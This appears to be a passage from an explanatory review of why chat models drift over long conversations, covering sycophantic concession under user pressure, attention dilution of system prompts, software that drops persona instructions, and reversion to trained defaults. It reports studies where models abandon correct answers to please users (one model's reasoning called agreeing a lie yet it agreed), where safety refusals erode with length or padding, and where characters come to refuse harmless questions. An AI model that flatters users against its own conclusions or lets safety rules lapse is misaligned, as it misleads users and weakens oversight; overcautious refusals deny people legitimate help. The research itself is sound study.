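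The models' stated positions shifted within the first few rounds of persuasion, while their choices of action kept shifting as the conversation went on. Longer reading of conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. With progressive texts, the shift came early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned that way. When Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to the survey questions, the shifts did not consistently shrink, which fits the idea that a model responds to the general character of the text in its context and not just to particular facts. The researchers measured beliefs straight after the reading or debate, so we can't tell from their results whether the shifts fade.

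How quickly a model gives way seems to depend on its starting position. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked 289 conversations over five turns. When the simulated user had a firm opinion, the model moved to the user's side in 44.0% of cases, usually from neutral. Models asked directly for their opinion typically answered at first that they had none, then gave way gradually. When the user argued without asking for an opinion, models often conceded from the first turn.

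The largest recent study found little gradual build-up. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 replies from eight models, using scripted conversations in which a user pushed one answer or opinion three times. Among the conversations that ended with the model on the user's side, the model had switched at the first push in 84.0%, at the second in 9.3% and at the third in 6.6%. As a share of all eligible conversations, about 11% switched at the first push and about 1% at each later push. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition.

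Two features of the accumulating-evidence theory can accommodate this apparent problem. First, a model with no answer of its own has a prior near even odds, so a single challenge can be enough to move it. On hard logic puzzles, models gave in to a wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they could not. Second, a user who repeats the same claim supplies little new evidence after the first time. In the conversations run by Tang and colleagues, where the user had to bring a new argument every turn, models kept collapsing well beyond turn 5. An adaptive user also moved DeepSeek V4 Pro more than a script did, with collapse rates at turn 5 of 50% versus 20%.

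Two other results from Tang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the accumulation account. A weakening position did not reliably predict a later collapse, although partial concessions should be steps towards one if the account is right. In the models whose written reasoning they could read, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50–89% of collapses, depending on the model and the type of question. In one example, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie, but its reply agreed anyway. So the transcript may change a model's replies without changing the conclusions it would reach about the facts. "Belief" in Bigelow and colleagues' formula is therefore best read only as the probability of a kind of reply.

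### A switch near turn 10

The steep middle of the curve should show up in single conversations as the model holding firm for a while and then changing suddenly. In an exploratory experiment published online, a student expected gradual drift but found something like this sudden change across 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B. Fourteen tested an instruction never to use contractions such as "don't", and the other 12 tested safety instructions. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, including all 12 on safety. The change was sharp in 20 of those 21, most often around turn 10.

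The sample is small, it covers one model, and the student recorded the model's internal activations only every five turns. A yes-or-no rule also makes any first violation look abrupt. The Bayesian account can explain such a switch, but so can a single well-aimed message or an instruction that the model stops using. The student did not change the earlier replies to see whether the switch would come at a different turn, a test needed to tell these explanations apart.

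### What the view predicts

If the transcript is the cause, its content should matter more than its length. Replacing early concessions with refusals should make later replies safer, even if the user's messages stay the same. A new conversation should remove the effect, as it did for the requests about Alex. Small differences in the first few replies should lead some otherwise identical conversations to steady compliance and others to steady refusal. The effect should also continue after the user stops pushing, because the concessions are still in the context.

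*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that in conversations between models, stances levelled off at values that differed from model to model. This conflicts with the simplest version of the explanation, in which every reply strengthens the pattern before it and models end up at extremes.

A fall after a peak is even harder to explain. In the formula, *N* counts the concessions in the context and cannot go down unless the software removes old turns, so a model that has been giving unsafe replies should keep giving them. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, however, the unsafe rate rose and then partly fell. On this view, the fall must have an additional cause, such as a return to the model's trained default or a change in what the user is asking. Yang and colleagues also saw models take back concessions within four turns. In conversations where the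 user's mood changed partway through, GPT-5.6 Luna had dropped the user's position by the last turn in 56.5% of the cases where it had earlier conceded, even though the concession was still in its context.

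## The case that the original instructions fade or drop out of the context

The system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it may make up half of the context at turn 1 and a fiftieth of it at turn 50. On the *dilution* view, early instructions lose influence because a fixed total of attention has to cover more and more text. If so, a long, friendly chat should weaken the instructions about as much as an equally long argument.

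In the extreme case, the software that assembles the context leaves the instructions out altogether. Judging only by the model's replies, this can look the same as fading.

### Attention as a weighted average

Chat models are *transformers*, neural networks in which tokens pass information to one another through a step that engineers call *attention*. Each layer of the network has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For the token it is processing, a head calculates a score for every token in the context so far, and then converts the scores into weights:

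*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

Here *s*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, *n* is the number of tokens, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. Each token also has a value vector *v*ⱼ, a list of numbers holding the information it can pass on. The output of the head is

*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

The weights are positive and sum to one, so this is a weighted average. Any weight that goes to a new token has to come from the others.

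Suppose a system prompt has *m* tokens, each with *w* times the weight of an ordinary token, in a context of *n* tokens. Its share of the attention is

share = *mw* / (*mw* + *n* − *m*)

For a system prompt of 500 tokens, each weighted 20 times an ordinary token, *mw* is 10,000.

| Context length | Calculation | Share left to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 10,000 / 10,500 | 95% |
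| 10,000 tokens | 10,000 / 19,500 | 51% |
| 100,000 tokens | 10,000 / 109,500 | 9% |

If each turn adds 500 tokens, the context reaches 10,000 tokens at turn 19 and 100,000 at turn 199.

The weight of 20 is only an illustration, and the share need not fall as the context grows. Because the weights are exponentials of the scores, a token needs a score only 3.0 higher than an ordinary token's to get 20 times the weight. Keeping the share at 51% in a context of 100,000 tokens would require a ratio of about 210, or a score 5.3 higher. A model that had learned in training to widen this gap by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in context length would show almost no dilution.

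The assumed weight also determines the shape of the decline. With a weight of 20 and 500 tokens per turn, the share is 95% at turn 1, 77% at turn 6 and 28% at turn 51, so about a quarter of the loss between turns 1 and 51 happens by turn 6. With no extra weight, the share is 50%, 14% and 2% at the same turns, and three-quarters of the loss happens by turn 6. The second curve resembles the one that Salmani and Lewis found for safe replies, but the match is weak evidence for the theory because nobody has measured the weight, and a different value would produce a different curve.

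Dilution also doesn't easily explain why models stop refusing. A model refuses to help with weapons mainly because training shaped its parameters, which extra text in the context can't dilute. Extra text can dilute safety instructions in a system prompt, like those that prevented most of Claude Fable 5.1's failures in conversations about suicide and self-harm. If dilution matters there, the instructions should help less as conversations get longer, but Anthropic scored whole conversations, so its results can't show whether that happens.

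### Why attention share is only a rough guide to influence

Attention weights multiply the value vectors, so a token with a large weight adds almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero, and a token with a small weight can still add a lot if its value vector is large. Averaging over heads can also be misleading. If one head puts nearly all its weight on the system prompt and a dozen others put almost none there, the average is low, but the one head still passes on the instruction.

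Information from the instructions can also travel indirectly. If a system prompt tells the model to write like a pirate, later replies can copy the style of the first reply without any direct attention to the system prompt. Similarly, a token can pick up information from the instructions in an early layer and pass it to other tokens in later layers. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) counts the possible routes in a simplified transformer. Each layer keeps a copy of its input and adds the output of attention, so the number of routes doubles with every layer. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers and therefore 4,096 routes.

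Huo and Johnson also blocked attention between different tokens in GPT-2, one layer at a time, and recorded how the model's patterns of repetition changed. Blocking attention in a layer that already concentrated it on a few tokens changed little, but doing so in a layer that spread it widely often left the model repeating a single token.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) is the best-known early study of dilution. Kenneth Li and colleagues gave two chatbots different personas through their system prompts and had them talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers linked this to a decline in attention to the system prompt, and proposed a method of giving the prompt more weight during text generation, which helped the model keep to its instructions. That is better evidence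 than a correlation between falling attention and falling obedience, but it doesn't establish the cause, because extra weight might strengthen an instruction regardless of what had weakened it. Both models are also several generations old.

### The tipping-point formula

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that two physicists at George Washington University, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, had found a formula for when a chatbot will start giving harmful answers. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes the study, which was published in *Patterns* on 8 October. Johnson and Huo had already derived a version of the formula for a single attention head in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). ScienceBlog's *Physics Breakthrough Reveals Why AI Systems Can Suddenly Turn On You* quotes their description of the mechanism as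 "a nonlinear dilution effect".

The formula uses three vectors. *A* represents the prompt, *B* an acceptable output and *D* an undesirable one. "Undesirable" can mean false, harmful, repetitive or off-topic, depending on what the researcher wants to predict. The dot product of two vectors, such as *A*·*B*, grows as they point more closely in the same direction and as they get longer. The number of acceptable outputs before the first undesirable one is *n*\*.

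The single-head version, which Huo and Johnson give as a limiting case of their later theory, takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the context holds the prompt followed by *n* acceptable outputs, and the latest token is one of those outputs. The head gives the prompt a score of *B*·*A* and each output a score of *B*·*B*. The prompt's weight relative to one output is therefore

*w* = exp(*B*·*A* − *B*·*B*)

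The head's output is an average of *A*, with weight *w*, and *n* copies of *B*, each with a weight of 1. The next output will be acceptable if this average has a larger dot product with *B* than with *D*. Setting the two dot products equal and solving for *n* gives

*n*\* ≈ *w* × [*A*·(*B* − *D*)] / [*B*·(*D* − *B*)]

The top of the fraction is how strongly the prompt pushes the model towards acceptable output. The bottom is how strongly each acceptable output, once it is in the context, pushes the model towards an undesirable one. With invented values of 5 for *w* (the prompt's relative weight), 2 for the top and 0.5 for the bottom, the model gives 20 acceptable outputs before it starts giving undesirable ones. Doubling *w* doubles that to 40.

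Acceptable text can push a model towards undesirable text. In the formula, this happens when *D* is long enough, or points near enough to *B*, for *B*·*D* to exceed *B*·*B*. If *B*·*D* is smaller than *B*·*B*, each acceptable output reinforces the next, and the model never tips, however small the prompt's share becomes. Dilution therefore cannot cause tipping on its own. It leaves the model open to other influences, but the newer text must also push the model towards undesirable text. This brings the theory close to the view that the transcript pulls the model along.

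This version ignores word order and most of what a model learns in training. The theory for many layers replaces the prompt's weight in one head with a "prompt-memory fraction", which adds up how much of the prompt survives along every route through the network. Tipping occurs when this fraction reaches a critical value. Huo and Johnson also removed everything except attention from GPT-2's layers and found that the model still ended up repeating itself. The other components changed the words and sometimes when the repetition began.

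#### Which models the tests covered

Johnson and Huo's February 2026 preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tested six models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Each model continued four prompts for 300 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. A Claude model and a human classified the 704 sentences as acceptable or undesirable, and agreed on every one. For the prompts about a flat Earth and about vaccines, the measurements went in the same direction in all six models. If both directions were equally likely in each model, the chance of all six matching would be about 3% for each prompt.

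Huo and Johnson's July 2026 paper adds larger models, up to EleutherAI's Pythia-12B. For each case, they compared the model's internal representation of the text with its representations of sample acceptable and undesirable phrases. They used this comparison to predict whether undesirable output would come immediately or only after some acceptable output, and they were right in 19 of 21 cases. For the *Patterns* study, Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports 18 correct predictions out of 19, on seven models from three developers.

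Telling whether a model will tip immediately or later is much easier than predicting how many replies it will give before it tips. Huo and Johnson also note that one kind of tipping is more common than the other in their cases, so always guessing the more common kind would be right more than half the time.

The choice of models is a bigger problem for explaining drift in chat assistants. The seven models in the July paper, all from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, were trained to continue text, not to act as assistants, so they have no trained refusals to lose. In the February tests they also continued a single prompt with no user replying, so the *n*\* in those tests counts pieces of one long output rather than turns.

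Europa Press reports that separate tests on leading commercial chatbots showed the patterns the formula suggests. The February preprint compares the theory with conversations that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, held with ChatGPT. The full transcripts aren't public, so the comparison covers only the general pattern, not the timing. In the theory, output can also alternate between acceptable and undesirable, and Johnson and Huo observed this in all six small models. But repeated switching is different from one peak followed by a partial fall.

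One reported experiment is evidence against length as the main cause. According to Europa Press, the physicists asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, harming people and self-harm in two different orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. The user's text was the same length both times, so dilution by itself can't explain the difference. Huo and Johnson also say their theory fits an observation from Stanford that the share of undesirable text in a conversation is more informative than the conversation's length.

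### Long contexts with the same request

The most direct way to test for dilution is to keep the request fixed and add irrelevant text. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) did this with AgentHarm, a set of tasks in which an AI agent is asked to use simulated tools, such as a search engine, for a harmful purpose like fraud or disinformation. A matching set of harmless tasks shows whether the agent can still do the work. The researchers added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, and in one case 800,000.

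The table shows what happened as they placed more random tokens after the task description.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's maximum context length | Fell by 10 percentage points |
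| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |

Grok's refusal rate started at 80%. At 200,000 tokens it had fallen to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose instead.

We can't predict from dilution alone whether refusals will rise or fall, because padding weakens everything else in the context at once. It leaves less attention for whatever in the request would trigger a refusal, but also for the details the model needs to carry the request out. Grok refused less often with more padding, but its performance on harmful tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and by 200,000 it could no longer complete even harmless ones.

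The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is also hard to interpret as greater caution. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused many of them. A model that has lost track of its task may reply that it can't help, and a judge could easily label that reply a refusal. The model refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its performance kept getting worse.

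The kind of padding mattered as well as the amount. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction than when it was random tokens, and it completed the fewest when the padding was descriptions of other tasks. This is consistent with dilution, since descriptions of other tasks could attract more attention per token than fiction does. But it means the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much dilution to expect.

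For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Simple dilution predicts no difference, because the weighted average contains the same number of tokens in both cases. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models handle attention across large gaps badly because such gaps are rare in training. If so, an instruction at the start of a conversation loses influence both because more text competes with it and because it gets farther away.

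These lengths are extreme for a chat. At 500 tokens per turn, a conversation reaches about 26,000 tokens by turn 51, and the worst failures came well beyond that. Grok's refusals did start falling gradually after 5,000 tokens, which an ordinary conversation can reach. But the test used one block of meaningless text instead of a conversation, and safety filters at the companies that host the models may have affected some of the results. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle long contexts better.

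The padding experiments and the addition task that Sinha and colleagues used therefore support the general claim that length alone can change what a model does. Neither study shows that length makes models steadily less safe.

### When the instruction is gone

In February 2026, a personal AI agent named Paul stopped behaving as Paul. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and its user talked to it through Discord, a messaging service. Between conversations, the software sent it automatic "heartbeat" messages prompting it to check whether anything needed attention. After a series of these, the user sent an ordinary greeting, and the agent replied that it had no direct access to Discord and referred to Paul as someone else.

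*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reports that when the persona was in the system prompt on every turn, the agent passed all 46 tests, including a word-for-word replay of the original incident. This counts against Fraile Navarro's initial hypothesis that heartbeats, which are repeated mechanical exchanges, had gradually pushed the persona aside, roughly as either dilution or a pull from the transcript would predict.

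The fault was in the software, which added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. From the second turn on, the model received the whole conversation without the instruction to be Paul. In one check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while all 21 messages of the history remained.

Because of this fault, Fraile Navarro could run an experiment that removed the instruction but kept the conversation. In the main test, the agent went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats and then received the greeting from the original incident. A reply counted as a failure if it contained an acknowledgement code meant only for the software, denied the connection to Discord or treated Paul as someone else.

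| Heartbeats before the greeting | Failures, persona sent every turn | Failures, persona sent only once | Identity failures, persona sent only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 7 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 15 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 0 of 20 | 37 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

When the persona was missing, one heartbeat caused failures in every session, while fifteen caused none when it was present. Repetition did change the form of the failures. After one heartbeat, half of the replies were only the acknowledgement code. After fifteen, none were, and the agent instead explained in full sentences that the message was for somebody else.

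These results rule out a gradual build-up as the cause of this incident, but they are a weak test of dilution in general. The full system prompt was around 11,000 tokens, assuming about four characters per token. Fifteen short exchanges could hardly have diluted a prompt of that size, and Fraile Navarro did not test conversations with hundreds of exchanges.

#### Restoring the persona

When Fraile Navarro put the persona back into the system prompt for the greeting, the agent answered properly in 10 of 10 sessions. It also did so in 10 of 10 sessions when the restored prompt left out the line saying the agent was on Discord, so the Discord line alone does not explain the recovery. In five other conversations, the persona was present at the start, missing on a later turn and back on the next. All five agents spoke of Paul as another person while the persona was missing and as themselves once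 it returned. With the same history, the agents' behaviour depended on the system prompt, so the change was not permanent.

Losing the instruction did not always cause identity failures. In another test, a human conversation full of details about the persona replaced the heartbeats before the software dropped the persona instruction, and none of the 20 sessions had an identity failure. The conversation apparently supplied enough information about Paul to make up for the missing instruction, as the transcript view would predict. Heartbeats contain almost nothing about who the agent is, but they are also automated, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of those two differences.

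The 0 of 20 may also overstate how well the persona survived, because Fraile Navarro scored how the agents handled the next message and asked agents directly who they were only in later tests. In one of those tests, the greeting did not mention Paul by name. All 10 agents without the persona prompt responded without visible confusion, but identified themselves as Claude when asked.

Apparent recoveries were misleading in the same way. In the original incident, normal conversation resumed after the user objected that they were reading the agent's messages on Discord. The same objection worked in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. In a separate and larger set of sessions, Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had the persona prompt throughout. These counts use a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro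 revised after coders disagreed about replies mentioning both Paul and Claude. Under the original scheme, the counts were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

The agents called themselves Claude, which is the model's identity from training. It is also the identity of the agent software, whose own system prompt remained after the persona had gone. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the agents returned to a trained default or followed the instructions they still had. The experiment also covered only one model and one set of software.

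Three months after the incident, another user reported the same underlying fault in OpenClaw, the open-source agent software on which Paul ran. The developers made the software send the persona on every turn by default, but kept the old behaviour as an option. Users of two other agent programs, Claude Code and pi, have reported similar losses of the system prompt.

### Other software causes of apparent reversion

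Software can also remove part of the history. Tang and colleagues, for example, kept only the ten most recent turns for their smallest models. If a rule appears only in an early user message, this kind of cut removes it all at once, and the model's behaviour may change on the next turn. The cut could also make the model's replies safer if the early turns contain its own concessions. Summarising the history can have either effect, depending on what the summary omits.

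A reminder can produce a sudden return to earlier behaviour. The five agents that resumed speaking as Paul did so as soon as the persona was restored, without any persuasion from the user. Someone who saw only the visible messages might have concluded that the agents had recovered unaided. Dongre and colleagues tested reminders of the original goal as part of their experiment, but a commercial product can add instructions without showing them to the user.

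Switching models, as ChatGPT may do in sensitive chats, can also look like reversion. The new model receives the same transcript but was trained differently, so it may refuse a request that the previous model had begun to answer. If the system later switches back, the refusals may stop.

The software may also hide some failures from users. The delivery system behind Paul dropped replies that contained only the acknowledgement code, so 9 of the 37 failed replies in the main experiment would never have reached the user. Another 19 would have arrived without the code at the end, which was the clearest sign of what had gone wrong. Fraile Navarro traced the missing persona by reading the software's source code, then confirmed it by recording the exact requests the software sent to the model. A researcher studying a commercial chatbot from outside usually can't do either, and so can't be sure that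 an instruction was still in the context when the model stopped following it.

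## The case that trained defaults reassert themselves

Training makes some ways of answering far more probable than others. With no special instructions, a chat model usually replies politely, in the voice of a helpful assistant, and declines a fairly predictable set of requests. A system prompt can make it answer as a vampire or a sarcastic consultant instead, but the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. On the reassertion view, the usual behaviour comes back after enough turns.

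Dilution explains how an instruction might lose its influence, but it doesn't predict what the model will do next. A model that stops playing a vampire could become incoherent, imitate the user or take on another character. The reassertion view predicts that it will answer as it would have with no assigned role. Researchers can check this by running the same conversation with and without the role. They also need to confirm that the role was still in the context. It wasn't when the agent called Paul went back to calling itself Claude, because its software had dropped the persona.

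### Fictional characters over 100 turns

Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The models ranged from small, 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Each character took part in two kinds of conversation, both 102 turns long. In one, the user interviewed the character about topics such as childhood memories and favourite books. In the other, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon. The researchers fixed all the user's messages in advance, and the user never argued with the model or asked it to drop the character.

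Testing a model at many points in a conversation would normally require a new long conversation for every test question. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this by generating each dialogue in advance and cutting copies of it at ten evenly spaced points, from zero turns to the full length. They added each test question to the end of each copy. For example, a model might receive the first 34 turns of Lestat's interview followed by a question from a safety test, which it would answer as if this were turn 35. At each point, every question therefore follows the same history, and no question can influence the answer to the next.

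A judge model rated the characters' replies for knowledge, style and staying in character. All three ratings fell over the dialogues, and they fell further when the user asked for ordinary help. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no persona.

The wording changed in the same direction. At the start, for example, Gemini's replies as Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, often contained "magnificent", while its replies without a persona contained phrases like "as an AI". Over the dialogues, wording typical of the characters became rarer and wording typical of the models without a persona became more common. By the last turn, the number of word patterns that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one had fallen by 41%. This is good evidence that the models were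 moving back toward their defaults, because incoherent replies, or replies in some third character, would not have come to resemble the replies without a persona.

Reversion improved safety. The characters at first answered more unsafe requests than the plain models did, but as the dialogues got longer, their refusal rate rose towards that of the plain models. But in Salmani and Lewis's hostile conversations, the safe-response rate fell with length, so safety can rise or fall as a conversation gets longer.

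Refusals of harmless questions don't fit this pattern. The characters also began by refusing these questions more often than the plain models did, so reversion should have made them refuse less, but in the interviews they refused more. After 102 turns, Gemini as Juno MacGuff, the sharp-tongued teenager from the film *Juno*, refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, while plain Gemini explained that she lives in cartoons. If long interviews make models refuse more of everything, some of the apparent gain in safety there isn't a return to the default. The conversations about recipes and travel are better evidence of reversion, because refusals of unsafe requests rose there without a similar rise for harmless ones.

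A missing instruction can't explain these results, because the persona stayed in the system prompt and every dialogue fit well within the model's context window. The longest dialogue, at about 110,000 tokens, filled less than half of that model's window.

The interviews are also hard to explain if the model simply continues the pattern in the transcript. By turn 100 the context contained dozens of replies in Lestat's voice, which should have been strong evidence that the next reply would be in his voice too. Fidelity fell anyway, though less than in the other dialogues. The ordinary requests are weaker evidence against this view, because every recipe a model provides makes the transcript look more like an ordinary assistant's.

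Dilution is harder to rule out. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the accumulating text weakens the persona description until the model's strong trained tendencies dominate. But the two kinds of dialogue still differed when compared at equal token counts, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

The model's default behavior also changes over a long conversation. When the user asked for ordinary help, the quality of answers to general test questions rose and then declined, with or without a persona. A fair test of reversion therefore compares the persona with the plain model at the same turn, rather than with the plain model's first reply.

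### Measuring the distance to the default

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) made this comparison at every turn of the conversation. They used DeepSeek-V3 to generate 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, divided equally between entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Three models each answered every script three times: with no persona, as a sarcastic consultant, and as a cold, machine-like consultant. This produced 90,000 replies. Both consultants had instructions to give sound advice, so only the manner was supposed to change.

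A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 7 on several measures. For each one, the distance to the default at turn *t* is

*D*ₜ = |*Y*ₜ(persona) − *Y*ₜ(default)|

where *Y*ₜ is the score of the reply to the same user message under each condition. If the sarcastic reply scores 6 for inappropriate communication and the default reply scores 1, the distance is 5. For the sarcastic persona, Reani and colleagues averaged the distances for harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. For the cold persona, they used empathic language and how human-like the reply seemed.

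| Model and persona | Distance early in the conversation | Distance late in the conversation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini, sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, cold | 2.71 | 1.96 | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini, cold | 2.61 | 2.12 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cold | 2.97 | 2.51 | 15% |

All six distances shrank, as the reassertion view predicts, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini lost most of their sarcasm and kept most of their coldness, while Gemini kept nearly all its sarcasm. Dilution alone would not predict such a gap between two personas in the same model, given the same user messages, unless one set of replies was much longer. A pull that depends on how far the persona conflicts with the model's training could explain the gap, but the reassertion view would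 then need to predict which personas a given model will resist, and at present it only describes the differences afterwards.

The distance can also shrink because the default replies change. Over 100 turns, DeepSeek's cold replies rose by 0.82 points on both of their measures, but the fitted distance fell by 1.15. If the cold replies stayed below the default ones throughout, the other 0.33 came from the default replies becoming less warm and human-like. The same subtraction for the other two models suggests that roughly 30–40% of the narrowing for the cold persona came from changes in the default replies rather than from the persona wearing off. The correction is tiny for DeepSeek's and GPT-4o-mini's sarcasm, so those two results are the study's best evidence of reversion.

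The subject of the conversation mattered too. Averaged over the models, the distance for the sarcastic persona fell by about 1.0 over 100 turns in conversations about entertainment and by 2.5 in those about finance. The cold persona faded most in conversations about mental health. Reani and colleagues think the pull may be strongest where the companies see the greatest risk in how a model communicates. A user who describes being in distress may also draw a warmer reply anyway. The study compares finished products, so it can't separate the effect of safety training from the effects of everything else the models learned.

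#### The sliding window

Reani and colleagues managed long conversations with a "sliding window", which normally means that the model receives only the more recent part of the history. They don't state the window's length or whether it kept the system prompt and the early turns, either in their account of the method or in the appendices. Each conversation started with the persona in the system prompt. If that prompt later dropped out of the window, the models returned to their defaults for the same reason Paul did.

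Gemini's results make it less likely that the software removed the instruction. According to the study, all three models ran under the same controller, and Gemini was still almost as sarcastic at the end as at the start. Without the instruction, it would have had to keep up the sarcasm by imitating its own recent replies. That is possible, since Paul's agents kept their identity without the instruction when the history contained enough about him. A published log of the exact text sent at, say, turn 80 would show whether the instruction was still included.

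The scoring also has a weakness. The judge saw three human-rated examples with each reply, and the examples changed between the early, middle and late parts of the conversation. If the late examples of sarcasm were milder, they could have lowered the judge's scores for late replies. But Gemini's scores hardly fell, which again counts against a large effect of this kind.

### Political agents and the model's own opinions

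The same pattern appeared earlier in studies of stance. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave language-model agents detailed background stories as Republicans or Democrats and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", represented the model's default opinion. After every round, each agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. These ratings were not added to the conversation, so they could not influence the debate.

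The main results come from GPT-3.5, though two other models of the time behaved similarly. On three of the four topics, the default agent leaned towards the Democrat, and the Republican moved far in that direction. On illegal immigration, where the default agent had no clear leaning, both partisans moved towards the middle.

When Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the default agent, the partisans still drifted towards the opinion it would have expressed, so persuasion by that agent doesn't fully explain the drift. Persuasion by the opposing party doesn't either, because two Republican agents debating each other became more moderate with no Democrat or default agent present. In comparable experiments, people with similar politics tend to become more extreme.

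The software resent each agent's background story for every reply, so the agents had not lost their instructions. Gradual dilution is also an unlikely explanation, because the largest changes came in the first round, when each agent had spoken only once, and little changed after the ninth reply.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the default. They asked a partisan agent 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the underlying model, Mistral 7B, on the 2,000 answers. When the original agents debated again with the same background stories, their ratings shifted towards the model's new leaning. This is stronger evidence than a drift that happens to end near the default, because the ratings shifted when the researchers changed the default. But the training may have changed the agents' opinions from the first reply. The default agent also took part in these debates,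 so its new arguments could have swayed the others.

#### Announcing the last round

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, found that a single prompt could also bring out the shift. Their debates had an opening statement, ten rounds and a closing statement. In one version, the software announced the end and asked for closing remarks. In the other, the agents received an ordinary prompt for another round. A judge scored each statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a proposition, and the researchers calculated a reversion ratio:

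*R* = (*M* − *F*) / (*M* − *O*)

Here *O* is the agent's score in its opening statement, *M* is its average score in the middle rounds and *F* is its final score. A ratio of 1 means the agent returned to its opening position, 0 means it stayed at its middle-round average, and a negative ratio means it moved even further from its opening position.

For Republican agents, the average ratio was −0.03 without the announcement and −2.18 with it. If a Republican agent opens at 6 and averages 5 in the middle rounds, a ratio of −0.03 means a final score of 4.97, and a ratio of −2.18 means a final score of 2.82. Announcing the end had much less effect on the Democratic agents, whose ratio went from 0.07 to 0.09, and on the neutral agents, whose ratio went from 0.31 to 0.43.

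The negative number means that the Republicans moved away from their character's opening position. On most topics they moved towards the Democratic side, where Bandaru and colleagues locate the model's own leaning. They interpret this shift as the model returning to its existing views when pressed to take a position.

The evidence for that interpretation is thin. Each topic had only ten debates, and the researchers did not test whether the difference in ratios was larger than chance would produce. The ratio is also unstable when an agent has barely moved. If the middle average is only 0.1 from the opening score, a final change of 0.22 is enough to produce a ratio of −2.2. The closing prompt asked the agents to reflect any shifts in their opinions, which may have led some to report one.

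Bandaru and colleagues also found movement in the opposite direction. When a neutral agent joined two Democrats or two Republicans, positions became more extreme on some topics. Pairs of partisans without a neutral agent did not become more extreme, which agrees with Taubenfeld and colleagues. So other speakers can override the default, at least over ten rounds.

### How a weak tendency can win by repetition

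It's not obvious why a default strong enough to determine the model's behavior at turn 80 doesn't do so at turn 1. One possible answer comes from research on how languages change. *Iterated learning* is a model of a chain of people in which each learns from the one before, as in the game of telephone. The first learner hears some sentences, infers the language behind them and produces new sentences. The second hears only those new sentences, and so on.

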